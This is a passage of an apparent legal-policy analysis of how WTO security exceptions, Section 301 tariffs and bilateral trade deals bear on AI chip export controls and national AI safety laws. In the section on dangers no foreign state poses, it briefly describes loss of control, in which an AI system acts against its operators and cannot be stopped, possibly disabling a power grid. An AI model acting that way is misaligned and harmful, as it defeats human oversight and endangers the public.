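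Bargaining has also won China concessions faster than a dispute panel could. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. About six weeks later the United States suspended that rule in exchange for China's suspension of new controls on rare earths, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) describes. Both suspensions now run until 10 January 2027, according to the Bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) and The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

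In 2022 the Chinese commerce ministry called legal action at the WTO "a necessary way to address our concerns", as quoted in *China starts WTO dispute against U.S. chip export curbs*. When the United States announced the data-centre rule in November 2026, the ministry threatened countermeasures and called for talks, but its remarks in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) do not mention the WTO. The two presidents were due to meet within days, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* (2026), which gave China another reason to negotiate. China can still revive DS615 but would have to extend the complaint again to cover the new rule.

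### Turning the claims against China

China restricts exports too, and many of its arguments in DS615 would work against its own rules.

| Chinese measure | Status in early December 2026 | Strongest claim |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on sending gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027 | Articles I and XI |
| Licences for seven rare earths and related magnets, for all destinations | In force | Article XI |
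| Licences for foreign-made goods with more than 0.1% Chinese material | Suspended until 10 January 2027 | Article XI, if it covers foreign-made goods |
| Bans or licences for 23 AI technologies | Proposed; exporters must already register | Article XI, if model weights are goods |

China's ban on mineral exports to the United States is the clearest breach, because it targets one named country. China announced the ban in December 2024, and many observers saw it as retaliation for American chip controls. China has since suspended it, but ordinary licensing and a separate ban on exports to US military users continue during the suspension, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). A complainant could still challenge the suspended ban as such, but would struggle to show much current harm.

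China has required licences to export seven rare earths to any country since April 2025, so a complainant would rely on Article XI unless officials favoured some destinations in practice. The EU and Japan are well placed to bring this claim because they and China belong to the MPIA, so they could obtain a final ruling. They also won the 2014 case against China's earlier rare-earth quotas, together with the United States. China did not invoke a security exception in that case, but it probably would now.

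The suspended rule on foreign-made goods would be the most awkward for China to defend. It required companies outside China to get a Chinese licence before exporting goods containing more than 0.1% Chinese material, according to Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* (2025). The rule would have had a similar effect to the one China complains about in DS615, where it says American rules on foreign-made chips force other WTO members to follow US policy.

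On 16 October 2026, China proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its catalogue of export bans and restrictions. The proposal was still a draft on 20 November, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), exporters would need a licence to transfer a large model's weights, source code or training methods if the model passed any of three thresholds: 10^26 training operations, two trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the weights), or a place in the world's top ten on any of several rankings. By 20 October, no released Chinese model was thought to have passed the training threshold, and only four had passed the parameter threshold.

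*China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry's stated reasons include preventing attacks on critical infrastructure and keeping AI under human control. China could therefore invoke the general exceptions as well as the security exception, and a panel would then examine whether the controls serve safety. The ministry also promised automatic licences for open-source releases. A complainant would ask why a model considered too dangerous to export to one customer without a full review can be released worldwide with almost no review. ChinaTalk describes the controls on frontier models as mainly protecting intellectual property, which would also weaken a safety defence.

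The complainant would first have to persuade a panel that model weights are goods. That argument is stronger against China's proposal than against the June order against Anthropic. According to the commerce ministry's explanation in etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國商務部：擬禁出口AI驅動惡意代碼生成與變異技術* (2026), installing a restricted model abroad counts as an export, but letting foreigners use it through an app or programming interface does not. China would control the transfer of a file, which resembles trade in goods, while the American order controlled access to a service.

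If GATT applied, a complainant could also bring an Article I claim. The ministry promised easier exports for some kinds of cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China initiated, and Article I would require China to extend that advantage to every WTO member. The trade analyst Wendy Cutler, quoted in The National's *China targets AI technology exports with new controls* (2026), expects the controls to give Beijing more say over how much companies export and to which countries. If officials used the licences to influence export volumes or destinations, a complainant could also bring "as applied" claims.

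## Defending a measure as national security

A government that pleads national security must show that its measure falls under one of a few headings, such as action in wartime or trade that supplies an army, and WTO panels have decided for themselves whether it does. The government does not have to prove that the measure was necessary, which is usually the hardest part of a defence under the general exceptions. A complainant can therefore argue that there is no emergency or that the goods are not military supplies, but it has almost no chance of persuading a panel that the government was wrong to think it needed the measure.

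The United States rejects even this limited review. No WTO panel has applied the exception to an export control or to AI, so any forecast of how a panel would rule on measures covering chips or AI models is an inference from rulings on a transit ban, television piracy, metal tariffs and product labels.

### What Article XXI allows

GATT's security exception, Article XXI, allows governments to keep secrets, protect their essential security interests and carry out their duties under the United Nations Charter. Most disputes concern paragraph (b), which covers action that a government "considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The action must also fall under one of the paragraph's three headings.

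| Clause | What it covers | AI measure that might fit |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Withholding information whose disclosure the government considers contrary to its essential security interests | Refusing to show a panel classified tests of a model |
| (b)(i) | Fissionable materials and their sources | None likely |
| (b)(ii) | Trade in arms, ammunition and "implements of war", and trade in other goods to supply a military establishment | A control on chips bound for an army's suppliers |
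| (b)(iii) | Action taken in time of war or "other emergency in international relations" | Any measure that protects security during the emergency |
| (c) | Duties under the UN Charter to maintain peace and security | A chip embargo ordered by the Security Council |

Article XXI does not repeat the ban on arbitrary discrimination that opens the general exceptions, so a government invoking it can single out one country, as the United States does with its chip controls.

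The agreement on intellectual property copies the wording of GATT's security exception, Article XXI. GATS has a close counterpart, Article XIV *bis*, whose military heading covers services supplied to provision a military establishment. The TBT Agreement has no version of Article XXI(b) and lists national security only as a legitimate aim. No panel has decided whether Article XXI can excuse a breach of the TBT Agreement.

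### The American case for self-judgement

The United States reads the words "which it considers" as governing all of paragraph (b), including the headings. On this view the exception is "self-judging", meaning that each government decides whether it applies and a panel can only record that the government has invoked it. USTR's *Saudi Arabia* (2019), a submission to the panel in a case between Qatar and Saudi Arabia, sets out the argument in full.

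The argument that Article XXI lets a government judge for itself what its security requires begins with the text. Article XXI covers action that a government "considers necessary", while the general exceptions refer to measures "necessary" for various aims, without the word "considers". The argument also holds that the negotiators provided for review elsewhere when they wanted it. For example, a government can bring a non-violation complaint only where it "considers and a panel or the Appellate Body determines" that the conditions are met. Article XXI does not mention a panel.

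USTR finds the same intention in the drafting history. Negotiators wrote the exception for the charter of an International Trade Organization, which never came into being, and GATT adopted the wording. The American draft of 1946 listed wartime security among the ordinary exceptions and did not mention what a government considered necessary. In 1947 the United States proposed moving security to a separate article and adding the words "which it may consider to be necessary". Negotiators soon strengthened this to "which it considers necessary". When the Dutch delegate worried about a loophole, the chairman replied that the atmosphere inside the new organisation would be the only efficient guarantee against abuse. According to an American summary that September, members could apply the exceptions "as they themselves may determine".

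For decades, many governments took the same view. In the 1949 debate on American export controls, Britain's delegate said that every country must be the judge "in the last resort" of its own security. Ghana defended its boycott of Portuguese goods in 1961 by saying that each government was the "sole judge" of what its security required. During the Falklands War of 1982, the European Communities restricted trade with Argentina and said that this "required neither notification, justification nor approval". Canada and Australia, which had taken similar measures, agreed that they owed GATT no justification.

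Another argument is that panels are not equipped to judge security matters. In its opening statement in a later case about Hong Kong, the United States said that a panel could not review a security judgement without substituting its own. A panel's three trade specialists do not have a government's intelligence reports, and Article XXI(a) lets the government withhold them.

### The case for review

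The main argument against the American reading is that the list in paragraph (b) would exclude nothing if a government could decide for itself that there was an emergency. The first panel to interpret the exception, in the WTO's *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019), accepted that the grammar allowed the American reading but rejected it for this reason. It added that war, arms shipments and fissionable materials are matters of fact that an outsider can check.

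The drafting history also supports review. John Leddy, the American delegate, wanted to keep out measures with a commercial purpose, and Australia dropped its reservation only after the United States assured it that the charter's dispute provisions would still apply. USTR replies that this assurance concerned only redress for lawful measures, which fits Leddy's explanation at the time. The panel read the same record as a compromise that gave governments latitude to determine their interests and the necessity of their actions, while the headings limited abuse.

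The panel also surveyed how governments had used the exception since 1948 and found no agreed practice. It gave no weight to Ghana's statement, because Portugal had not yet joined GATT and neither country owed the other anything under it. It also did not treat other governments' silence as consent. *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* (2024), a law-review article, reviews many of the same incidents and also concludes that they do not show that the clause is wholly self-judging. One of these incidents, Sweden's 1975 import quotas on shoes, suggests why governments might want some review. Sweden argued that its defence planning required a domestic footwear industry.

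The American argument that each country judges its own security measures is convincing on necessity, because "it considers" directly precedes "necessary" in the text, and panels have accepted the argument on that point. It is much weaker on whether a measure falls under one of the exception's listed headings. The United States has at least been consistent, while the EU, which opposed review in 1982, now argues for it.

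### Russia's transit bans (2019)

After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and fighting broke out in eastern Ukraine, Russia restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory by road and rail. It barred some goods bound for Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic and made the rest enter from Belarus. Ukraine complained to the WTO. Russia replied that the panel had no jurisdiction once Russia had invoked Article XXI. It barely described the emergency, but put a "hypothetical question" to the panel about a country with unrest across its border and pointed to a passage in one of Ukraine's reports to show that the situation was real.

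The panel decided that it could review the defence. It said that an emergency in international relations generally means armed conflict, latent armed conflict, "heightened tension or crisis", or general instability in or around a state. Political and economic disputes are not enough unless they also threaten defence interests or public order. The panel readily found that an emergency existed, regardless of who had caused it, because the UN General Assembly had recognised an armed conflict and several countries had imposed sanctions on Russia.

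The panel described "essential security interests" as protecting territory and population from external threats and keeping order at home. Each government generally defines these interests for itself, but it must do so in good faith and explain them well enough to show that they are genuine. The further a situation is from war, the more the government has to explain. The panel found Russia's hints about its interests "minimally satisfactory" only because the emergency was so close to war.

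Finally, the panel looked at the link between the bans and those interests. Ukraine said that Russia was retaliating for a trade agreement between Ukraine and the EU. The panel agreed that the 2016 bans were a direct response to that agreement, but found this only a partial explanation because the agreement was connected to the conflict. It required only that the bans be "not implausible" as protection for Russia's security. It let Russia decide whether the bans were necessary, and ruled in Russia's favor.

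WTO members adopted the report in April 2019 without an appeal. It is still the only report on the security exception they have adopted.

### Pirated sports broadcasts in Saudi Arabia (2020)

In June 2017 Saudi Arabia and several other countries broke off relations with Qatar, which Saudi Arabia accused of supporting terrorism. A Qatari company held exclusive rights to broadcast sports in the region, and a Saudi company used its material without permission. According to WITA, an association of trade professionals, the Qatari company could not hire Saudi lawyers to sue, and the Saudi authorities did not bring criminal proceedings.

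The panel borrowed the test from the Russian case. International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *Saudi Arabia-IP Rights and the security exception* (2020) points out that it did so largely because both parties and most of the other participating governments accepted the test. The panel found an emergency and a genuine security interest in protecting Saudis from terrorism and extremism. Saudi Arabia was trying to end all contact with Qataris, so keeping a Qatari company away from Saudi lawyers could plausibly serve that interest. But the panel saw no such connection in the failure to prosecute commercial piracy, which also hurt rights holders from other countries. The exception therefore excused only the denial of lawyers.

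Saudi Arabia appealed to the vacant Appellate Body, and the two governments dropped the case in 2022 after restoring relations. The ruling still shows that part of a measure can fail the plausibility test even when the emergency is real.

### Steel, aluminium and Hong Kong (2022)

In 2018 the United States put tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium, saying that imports were weakening industries on which its defence depended. China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye brought separate cases. According to Third World Network, WTO panels found in December 2022 that the tariffs broke American promises on tariff rates and equal treatment, and that the United States had not adopted them in time of war or other emergency. A general concern about military supplies and critical infrastructure was not enough. Jaffe notes that the panels objected mainly to the lack of an emergency, not to the link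 between the tariffs and national security.

Later that month, another panel ruled on a US labeling requirement. China had imposed a national security law on Hong Kong in 2020, and the United States responded by requiring goods made there to be marked "China" instead of "Hong Kong". The case note *United States–Origin Marking Requirement* explains that the panel found the rule treated Hong Kong's products worse than those of other places. The panel accepted that the United States and other members were "highly concerned" about human rights in Hong Kong, as quoted by the South China Morning Post, but found that the situation was not grave enough to justify the rule on national security grounds.

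That panel also defined an emergency differently. It required a state of affairs "of the utmost gravity", in which relations between states or other participants in international relations have broken down or nearly broken down. This sounds more demanding than the "heightened tension or crisis" of the Russian case, but the new definition is broader in one way, because the panel declined to require that an emergency involve military interests.

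The United States appealed all five reports to the vacant Appellate Body, so none of them binds it. According to The Spokesman-Review, the US trade spokesman said the country would not let the WTO decide matters of essential security and did not intend to drop the marking rule. USTR's *Origin Marking Requirement* still lists the marking case as pending.

### What a panel decides and what it leaves to the government

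| Question | Who decides | How closely a panel looks |
|---|---|---|
| Does the measure fall under one of the headings? | The panel | It examines the facts for itself |
| What are the government's essential security interests? | The government | It checks for good faith and a clear enough explanation |
| Does the measure have anything to do with them? | The panel | It asks only whether the link is implausible |
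| Is the measure necessary? | The government | It does not look |

The premise of an AI measure can matter at several of these points, with different results. A government might restrict chip exports during a war on the premise that the chips would improve the enemy's weapons, and the complainant might have experts who say older chips would do just as well. Under the general exceptions, that evidence could defeat the measure. Under Article XXI(b)(iii), it would hardly matter, because a panel would need only to find it plausible that better chips help an army. But if the complainant showed that there was no war or other emergency, the government would lose under that provision even if every expert agreed with it about the chips.

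A complainant can therefore fully contest whether an emergency exists, but can contest whether a technology is dangerous only if that claim is close to absurd or a cover for something else. Jaffe observes that no panel has yet rejected a government's account of its essential security interests. The clearest example of bad faith in the Russian ruling was a government that relabels an ordinary trade interest as a security interest. To prove this, a complainant would need evidence like a minister's admission that a chip control was meant to win sales for domestic companies.

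A government cannot easily use secrecy to avoid the questions a panel examines. Russia argued that Article XXI(a) entitled it to withhold further explanation, and Ukraine replied that Russia could not use secrecy to escape its burden of proof. The panel did not need to decide the point, because public documents showed that a conflict existed. A government whose only evidence of an emergency is classified would risk failing to prove its case.

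In the Russian case, the panel considered the security exception first, but later panels have first considered whether there was a breach. Jaffe expects a panel on the chip controls to follow the later order. Even if the United States won on the security exception, it might therefore receive an official finding that its controls breached GATT.

### Whether an emergency covers the chip controls

The United States would have difficulty relying on the emergency heading. International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *The Russia – Traffic in Transit Panel Report* (2019) suggested that the "heightened tension or crisis" in that ruling could describe the United States' position, though its author called this perhaps a minority view. After the Hong Kong ruling, that is harder to argue about China. The two governments have kept negotiating, have suspended export restrictions in exchange for each other's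 concessions, and still trade on a large scale. In January 2026 the United States made it easier to license sales of a powerful Nvidia chip to China, which governments don't usually do when relations have broken down.

A blockade of Taiwan or an armed clash at sea would quickly change the answer. But the heading covers only action "taken in time of" an emergency, so it might not excuse the controls for the years they applied before the emergency began.

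### Chips as military supplies

The second heading of paragraph (b) covers trade in weapons and "implements of war", and trade in other goods carried on "directly or indirectly for the purpose of supplying a military establishment". It does not require an emergency, and no panel has applied it. Jaffe considers it the best American defence of the chip controls, partly because the panel in the Hong Kong case remarked that this heading, unlike the one on emergencies, does not refer to the gravity of a situation.

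Jaffe relies on a test that the legal scholar Kentaro Ikeda proposed in 2021. Its factors are how likely an item is to reach a military, how sensitive and widely used it is in military terms, and whether the government restricting it is involved in military tension. Ikeda thought that a chip built to military specifications might be an implement of war, but that an ordinary commercial chip would qualify only if someone was buying it to supply a military. Jaffe argues that many chips meet that condition, citing a January 2024 Reuters report that the Chinese military had obtained Nvidia chips despite the American ban.

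Scholars who doubt that the controls qualify put more weight on the word "purpose". Armies could use almost any advanced chip, but the text refers to trade carried on for the purpose of supplying them. Czechoslovakia made this point in 1949, warning that "practically everything may be a possible element of war potential". The drafting history supports a limit on the clause. In 1947 Australia proposed an exception for export bans that a government considered necessary to its long-term defence plans, and the American delegate objected that one could restrict almost anything on that ground. When Australia asked about iron ore that would go to an ordinary smelter and end up with another country's military, the American delegate answered that the clause would apply if the exporting country was satisfied that the transaction was meant to supply a military, "immediately or ultimately".

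That answer helps both sides. A government can restrict an export even when the buyer is civilian, but the restriction must still relate to the purpose of the transaction. The answer also leaves room for the exporting government's own judgement, and a panel that had deferred to governments on necessity might partly defer here too. In 1949 the United States described an order for ball bearings that the buyer said were for farm machinery. American experts concluded from the bearings' size and precision that they were meant for aircraft or other military use. Officials can draw that kind of conclusion more easily about one shipment than about a whole class of chips.

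Suppose the United States refuses licences for 100,000 commercial chips and has intelligence that 5,000 of them would reach military laboratories. On the narrow reading, the exception covers only the 5,000, and the United States must explain why it could not identify the buyers. The broad reading extends the exception to all 100,000 if nobody can reliably tell which chips will be diverted. The panel in the Russian case suggested a position between the two, noting that "relating to" has elsewhere meant "a close and genuine relationship of ends and means". A blanket ban might meet that standard if diversion was common and hard to detect, but probably not if only a few dozen chips had ever been diverted.

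Some of the controls would be easier to defend as national security measures than others. A licence requirement for a company that supplies missile laboratories is easy to defend. The November 2026 rule on data centres is harder, because it can apply when a Chinese games company rents computing power in Malaysia. The defence also depends on the controls' stated aims. Jaffe reports that an American official said in 2024 that the controls were meant to impede China's military modernisation, its weapons of mass destruction and its ability to repress human rights. Repression is a serious concern, but a police force that uses chips for surveillance is not normally a military establishment. Preserving a technological lead is even harder to defend as a security aim, unless the United States can show that the lead is a military one.

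On balance, the narrow controls seem likely to qualify, and the broadest ones seem doubtful. A complainant can directly contest part of the premise here, because the heading applies only if chips of a certain kind in fact supply an army. A panel would leave the question of necessity to the government, but it should not leave this factual question wholly to it.

The order that cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models in June 2026 would be harder to defend. It applied to all foreign nationals, including citizens of allied countries. The military heading in GATS covers only services that provision a military establishment, so it would not cover services sold to a Canadian law firm, for example. The United States would have to argue that it could not separate the few dangerous users from everyone else in time, and that argument would weaken the longer the order lasted.

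### A danger that no foreign state poses

Some AI safety rules are meant to prevent catastrophic misuse, such as a terrorist group using a model to design a pathogen. Others address loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. Either can happen without a foreign government's involvement. The example law's pre-sale test could serve both aims.

Such a law would easily satisfy the part of the test that panels leave to governments. Protecting the population from a pathogen and keeping order when an AI system disables a power grid are plainly essential interests, and testing models plausibly helps with both. The law is harder to fit under one of the headings. It has nothing to do with nuclear materials or supplying an army, so the only heading left is "war or other emergency in international relations".

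A national security defense may not require a hostile state. The panel in the Russian case defined international relations as political interaction "primarily" among states, and it counted armed conflict between a government and private groups as war. The panel in the Hong Kong case mentioned "other participants" besides states. An attack with an AI-designed pathogen that closed borders and set governments against one another could therefore be an emergency in international relations even if a small group carried it out. But the emergency must still be international, and a dangerous model made and used in one country might cause only a national one.

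Timing is a bigger obstacle, because the heading covers action taken *during* an emergency and a safety test is meant to prevent one. A government that adopted the example law when there was no emergency could not justify it by a catastrophe that might happen later. It might argue that rapid progress in AI is already a crisis, but general worry about a technology seems closer to the American concern about its steel industry than to the fighting in Ukraine. A temporary ban on downloads in the weeks after a major attack would be much easier to defend.

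A regulator would therefore do better to rely on the general exceptions, which cover threats to life whatever their source. The measure would then have to pass the necessity test, even if the law had "national security" in its title.

The law is closer to the security exception's usual subject if the danger comes from a foreign state, for example because a developer's home government could order the developer to put a hidden flaw in a model. The exception still requires an emergency. The EU would face the same difficulty if it used the exception to defend its proposed restrictions on "high-risk suppliers" from countries it distrusts.

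### The broader exception in the USMCA

Under Article 32.2 of the USMCA, nothing in the agreement prevents a member from applying measures that it "considers necessary" for "the protection of its own essential security interests". Unlike GATT's security exception, the article has no list of qualifying subjects and does not mention war, emergencies or military supplies. The exception in NAFTA, the USMCA's predecessor, had a list much like GATT's, which suggests that the negotiators left the list out on purpose. The CPTPP has a clause similar to the USMCA's, also without a list.

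Canada could therefore defend the example law against an American complaint under the USMCA without proving an emergency. It would say that it considers the test necessary to protect Canadians from a catastrophic attack, and a panel would have little to examine beyond that. The United States could defend an order cutting off Canadian access to a model in the same way.

A USMCA panel might still require a party to invoke the security exception in good faith. Several older American trade agreements, including those with Peru and South Korea, have a footnote under which the panel "shall find that the exception applies" if a party invokes it. The USMCA has no such footnote. A complainant could argue that USMCA panels therefore keep some power to reject a pretext, such as a tariff on maple syrup justified as a defence measure. The United States would reply that the main text is clear enough without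 the footnote. No panel has decided the question.

This affects the choice of forum. If Canada challenged an American AI measure at the WTO, the panel would check whether there was an emergency, but the United States could appeal the report to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the appeal. Under the USMCA, the United States could not appeal, but it would have a much better chance of winning.

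### Proposals to rewrite or bypass the exception

Governments seldom relied on the exception for about seventy years, which the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, attributes to self-restraint. Security-based trade restrictions have since multiplied, and reform of the exception has become tied to broader reform of dispute settlement. Before the ministerial conference of February 2024, the United States had made review of Article XXI(b) a key sticking point in the reform talks, according to Akin Gump's *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception*.

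After losing the steel and Hong Kong cases, the United States said in January 2023 that it would seek an authoritative interpretation, a formal decision by WTO members on what a treaty provision means. The decision would confirm that each government judges its own security. It would need the support of three-quarters of the members, currently 125 of 166. Many members have asked panels to review security claims, so the United States would struggle to get enough votes.

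Other proposals would keep the text and change how governments act under it. Scholars have suggested that governments notify their security measures, discuss them in a WTO committee, limit how long they last and choose those that do least harm to other members. Maruyama and Wolff's rebalancing plan would let injured members withdraw concessions instead of litigating. Notification is the easiest of these to agree on, but it has a poor record. GATT members decided in 1982 that governments should inform one another of such measures as fully as possible. Ukraine later complained that Russia had notified none of its transit bans, but Russia still won the case.

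In a December 2025 paper on WTO reform, the United States repeated that security is for each government to judge. As far as the public record shows, the ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, the following March adopted no interpretation or amendment of Article XXI. Panels can therefore keep reviewing security claims, and the United States can keep appealing their rulings.

If the United States had won its argument that every government judges its own security, the result could also have hurt it, because China could then defend its licences for rare earths and its proposed controls on AI models simply by invoking Article XXI.

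## Pressure by tariffs and bilateral agreements without a judge

The United States can penalise a country for its AI law without going to a tribunal. Under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) investigates the law and can impose a tariff if it finds the law unreasonable. USTR does not have to find a treaty breach or give weight to the foreign government's experts, so it can reject the law's premise. No such case against an AI safety law was publicly known by early December 2026. The nearest examples concern Brazil's digital trade rules and German drug prices.

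### How a Section 301 case proceeds

If another country adopts the example law and an American developer objects to the 90-day wait, the developer cannot bring a WTO case, but it can petition USTR under Section 301. USTR then has 45 days to decide whether to investigate. USTR can also start a case itself, sometimes because the president tells it to. The statute, in the United States Code's *Enforcement of United States Rights Under Trade Agreements* (2024), requires USTR to publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

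USTR must then ask the foreign government for consultations. If the case involves a trade agreement and the talks fail, USTR has to use that agreement's dispute procedure. If USTR alleges only that the law is unfair, it can decide without a tribunal and has 12 months to do so. Before deciding, it normally has to invite comments and hold a hearing if an interested person requests one, but it can do both afterward if it considers the matter urgent.

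If USTR finds against the law, it can put tariffs on any of the country's goods, including those unrelated to AI. It can also charge fees on the country's services or refuse licences to its service companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Section 301 Tariffs to Address Forced Labor* (2026) notes that the statute sets no maximum tariff. The measures end after four years unless the petitioner or an American industry asks to keep them.

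USTR can also impose a larger penalty when it alleges only that a foreign law is unreasonable than when it alleges a treaty breach. The statute requires the response to a breach to equal the harm in value, but the response to an unreasonable law need only be "appropriate". In the earlier calculation, a foreign provider lost $180 million a year to the 90-day wait, and WTO arbitrators would not allow retaliation above that amount. A 10% American tariff on $10 billion of the country's goods would cost importers up to $1 billion a year, more than five times as much.

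### What "unreasonable" allows

USTR can act against an unreasonable or discriminatory practice that burdens or restricts American commerce. A practice is unreasonable if it is "unfair and inequitable", even when it violates no American legal right. USTR could call the example law discriminatory because every developer in the queue is foreign. It could also call the wait unfair if it decided that models above the threshold are not especially dangerous or that the test achieves nothing.

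A WTO panel would ask whether qualified and respected experts supported the foreign government's view of the danger. Section 301 does not require USTR to apply this test or to identify a less restrictive measure that would protect the public equally well.

USTR can also object when a country lacks a law. On 2 June 2026 it found that 60 economies had acted unreasonably by failing to keep out goods made with forced labour. It said 54 had no import ban and the other six did not enforce theirs effectively. By similar reasoning, it could penalise a country for failing to restrict Chinese AI models that the United States considers dangerous.

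An importer who pays the tariffs can challenge USTR's decision in the U.S. Court of International Trade, which reviews whether USTR stayed within the statute and had substantial evidence. The Congressional Research Service suggests that judges might doubt whether Congress meant the word "unreasonable" to justify tariffs on nearly all imports. That argument would be much weaker against a case about one country's AI law, because most past cases also concerned a single country.

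A court may also let USTR fix a poorly explained decision. In litigation over tariffs on China, the trade court found that USTR had not properly answered critical comments, let it supply more reasons and then upheld the tariffs. An appeals court agreed in September 2025 that USTR could extend tariffs after China retaliated. Judges in these cases decide whether USTR followed American law, not whether the foreign country was entitled to its policy.

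### The tariffs of 2026

Section 301 became more important after February 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that an emergency-powers law did not authorise the president's global tariffs. The administration imposed a temporary 10% tariff under another statute and opened two large groups of Section 301 cases, one on forced labour and one on excess manufacturing capacity. According to Covington's *Current and Forthcoming Section 301 Trade Actions by the Trump Administration* (2026), officials presented both as ways to replicate the tariffs the court had struck down.

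USTR reached its forced-labour findings 82 days after opening the cases. Tariffs of 10% to 12.5% took effect on 24 July, hours after USTR announced its final decision.

On 25 November, USTR found that excess capacity in 14 economies was unreasonable and proposed further tariffs, according to The National Law Review (2026). The proposed rates are up to 15% for the EU and Japan and up to 35% for Vietnam. USTR also proposed a higher rate for 11 of the economies, which it could impose if it judged consultations or existing commitments unsatisfactory. That rate would be 20% for the EU and up to 40% for China. Hearings begin on 25 January 2027.

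*EU weist US-Vorwürfe wegen Überkapazitäten zurück* (Frankl, 2026) reports that the European Commission rejected the premise that Europe is a source of structural excess capacity. The Commission said Europe was among the places most exposed to other countries' excess production. It can send evidence to USTR, but USTR decides whether the evidence changes anything. Lincicome (2026) had already criticised USTR for using 80% of capacity as a benchmark and for comparing data from very different economies.

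None of these findings concerns AI safety, and those on the EU are about cars, chemicals and pharmaceuticals. But the United States could use the higher alternative rates to press for changes in other laws. In a 2025 agreement at Turnberry in Scotland, the EU and the United States promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers" (quoted in International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *Jamieson Greer on Not Getting Fooled by Discriminatory EU Tech Regulations*, 2026). If USTR decided that the AI Act was such a barrier, it could call the EU's performance unsatisfactory and apply the 20% rate.

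The cases against Brazil and Germany are better guides to how USTR might treat a regulation. The Paypers' *US opens Section 301 probe into Brazil's trade practices* (2025) describes an investigation into digital trade, tariffs, enforcement standards and market access. The investigation also covered ethanol and illegal deforestation, and it ended in a 25% tariff in July 2026. Because the case combined so many complaints, nobody can tell how much of the tariff is a response to the digital rules.

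USTR opened the German case in June 2026, while Germany was still considering new limits on drug prices. Germany approved the changes three weeks later. USTR can evidently act against a bill before it becomes law, though the threat did not stop this one.

### The announced case against EU technology fines

On 23 July 2026, the European Commission fined Google €890 million. In USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026), US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer complained about this fine and about two recent actions under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on competition among large online platforms. The next day, President Trump announced an investigation into EU fines on American technology companies. He called his social-media post formal notice of the investigation, according to Euronews' *EU seeks dialogue with US as tensions rise after Google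 fine* (2026).

The post did not open a Section 301 case. TrendForce's *Google Fined €890 Million by the EU* (2026) pointed out a few days later that USTR would still have to publish a notice and define the investigation's scope. In August, Covington wrote that USTR might open a case. On 28 November, the Townhall column *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026) was still urging the president to open one, so USTR had apparently not done so four months after the announcement.

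The case has no official scope until USTR publishes a notice. Trump's announcement was about fines, and Greer's statement does not mention the AI Act, but USTR could still include it. ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) argues that the Digital Markets Act is discriminatory in practice because five of the seven companies it covers are American. USTR could make a similar argument about the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations, although the French developer Mistral is thought to have crossed it too.

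The Townhall column also quotes France's Europe minister, Benjamin Haddad, calling a fine of about $5 billion on Google "a new revenue stream". Such a remark would help a complainant in any forum, but a WTO panel would weigh it against the law's text and structure, while USTR could treat it as enough to show unfairness.

The United States can also apply pressure without opening a case, holding a hearing or publishing findings. In December 2025, American officials made clear that they would not lower steel and aluminium tariffs unless the EU eased some of its digital rules, according to Bloomberg's *EU Pushes Back Against US Effort to Change Bloc’s Tech Rules* (2025). They repeated the warning in October 2026, according to a POLITICO report quoted by Penfrat (2026).

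The evidence on whether such threats work is mixed. Mediafax's *UE vrea să restricționeze accesul copiilor la rețelele sociale*, citing the Financial Times, reports that tariff threats have influenced how the Commission handles cases against American companies. One European official said the Commission avoids unnecessary provocations. Anthony Whelan, the EU's most senior competition official, denied that the pressure stops the Commission from opening investigations, and the Google fine partly supports his denial. Under similar pressure, the AI Office could delay a fine or accept weaker promises from a developer. Outsiders would find this hard to detect because the AI Act would not change.

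### AI in the report on trade barriers

USTR's annual report on foreign trade barriers often indicates what the agency may challenge next. Appleton describes two AI-related entries in the March 2026 edition. In one, USTR criticises Japan's subsidies for buying AI chips and building national AI infrastructure, saying they created "an uneven playing field" for American cloud companies. In the other, it treats Canada's plan for a government-controlled cloud as a procurement concern.

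Both entries are about industrial policy. They suggest that USTR objects when governments try to depend less on American suppliers, but they are weak evidence about how it would treat a safety test. An entry in the report has no legal effect by itself.

### The Agreements on Reciprocal Trade

The United States has also used tariffs to obtain promises about future laws. In its Agreements on Reciprocal Trade, a partner makes policy commitments in return for a lower or more predictable American tariff. Appleton had examined nine of these agreements by June 2026 and found recurring clauses on export controls, investment screening and companies controlled from third countries. All nine prohibit digital services taxes.

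The agreement Malaysia signed in October 2025 illustrates the most unusual commitment. If the United States restricts imports of a third country's good or service and considers the restriction relevant to its economic or national security, it can notify Malaysia. Malaysia must then adopt a measure with "equivalent restrictive effect" or agree on a timetable for one.

Suppose the United States banned a Chinese AI service, saying it could leak users' data to the Chinese government. The clause would apply because the United States considered the ban relevant to its own security, and Malaysia would have no tribunal in which to dispute that judgement. Malaysia's best argument would be that the clause is meant to address a "shared" concern and that Malaysia does not share the American view of the service. The United States could answer with a tariff.

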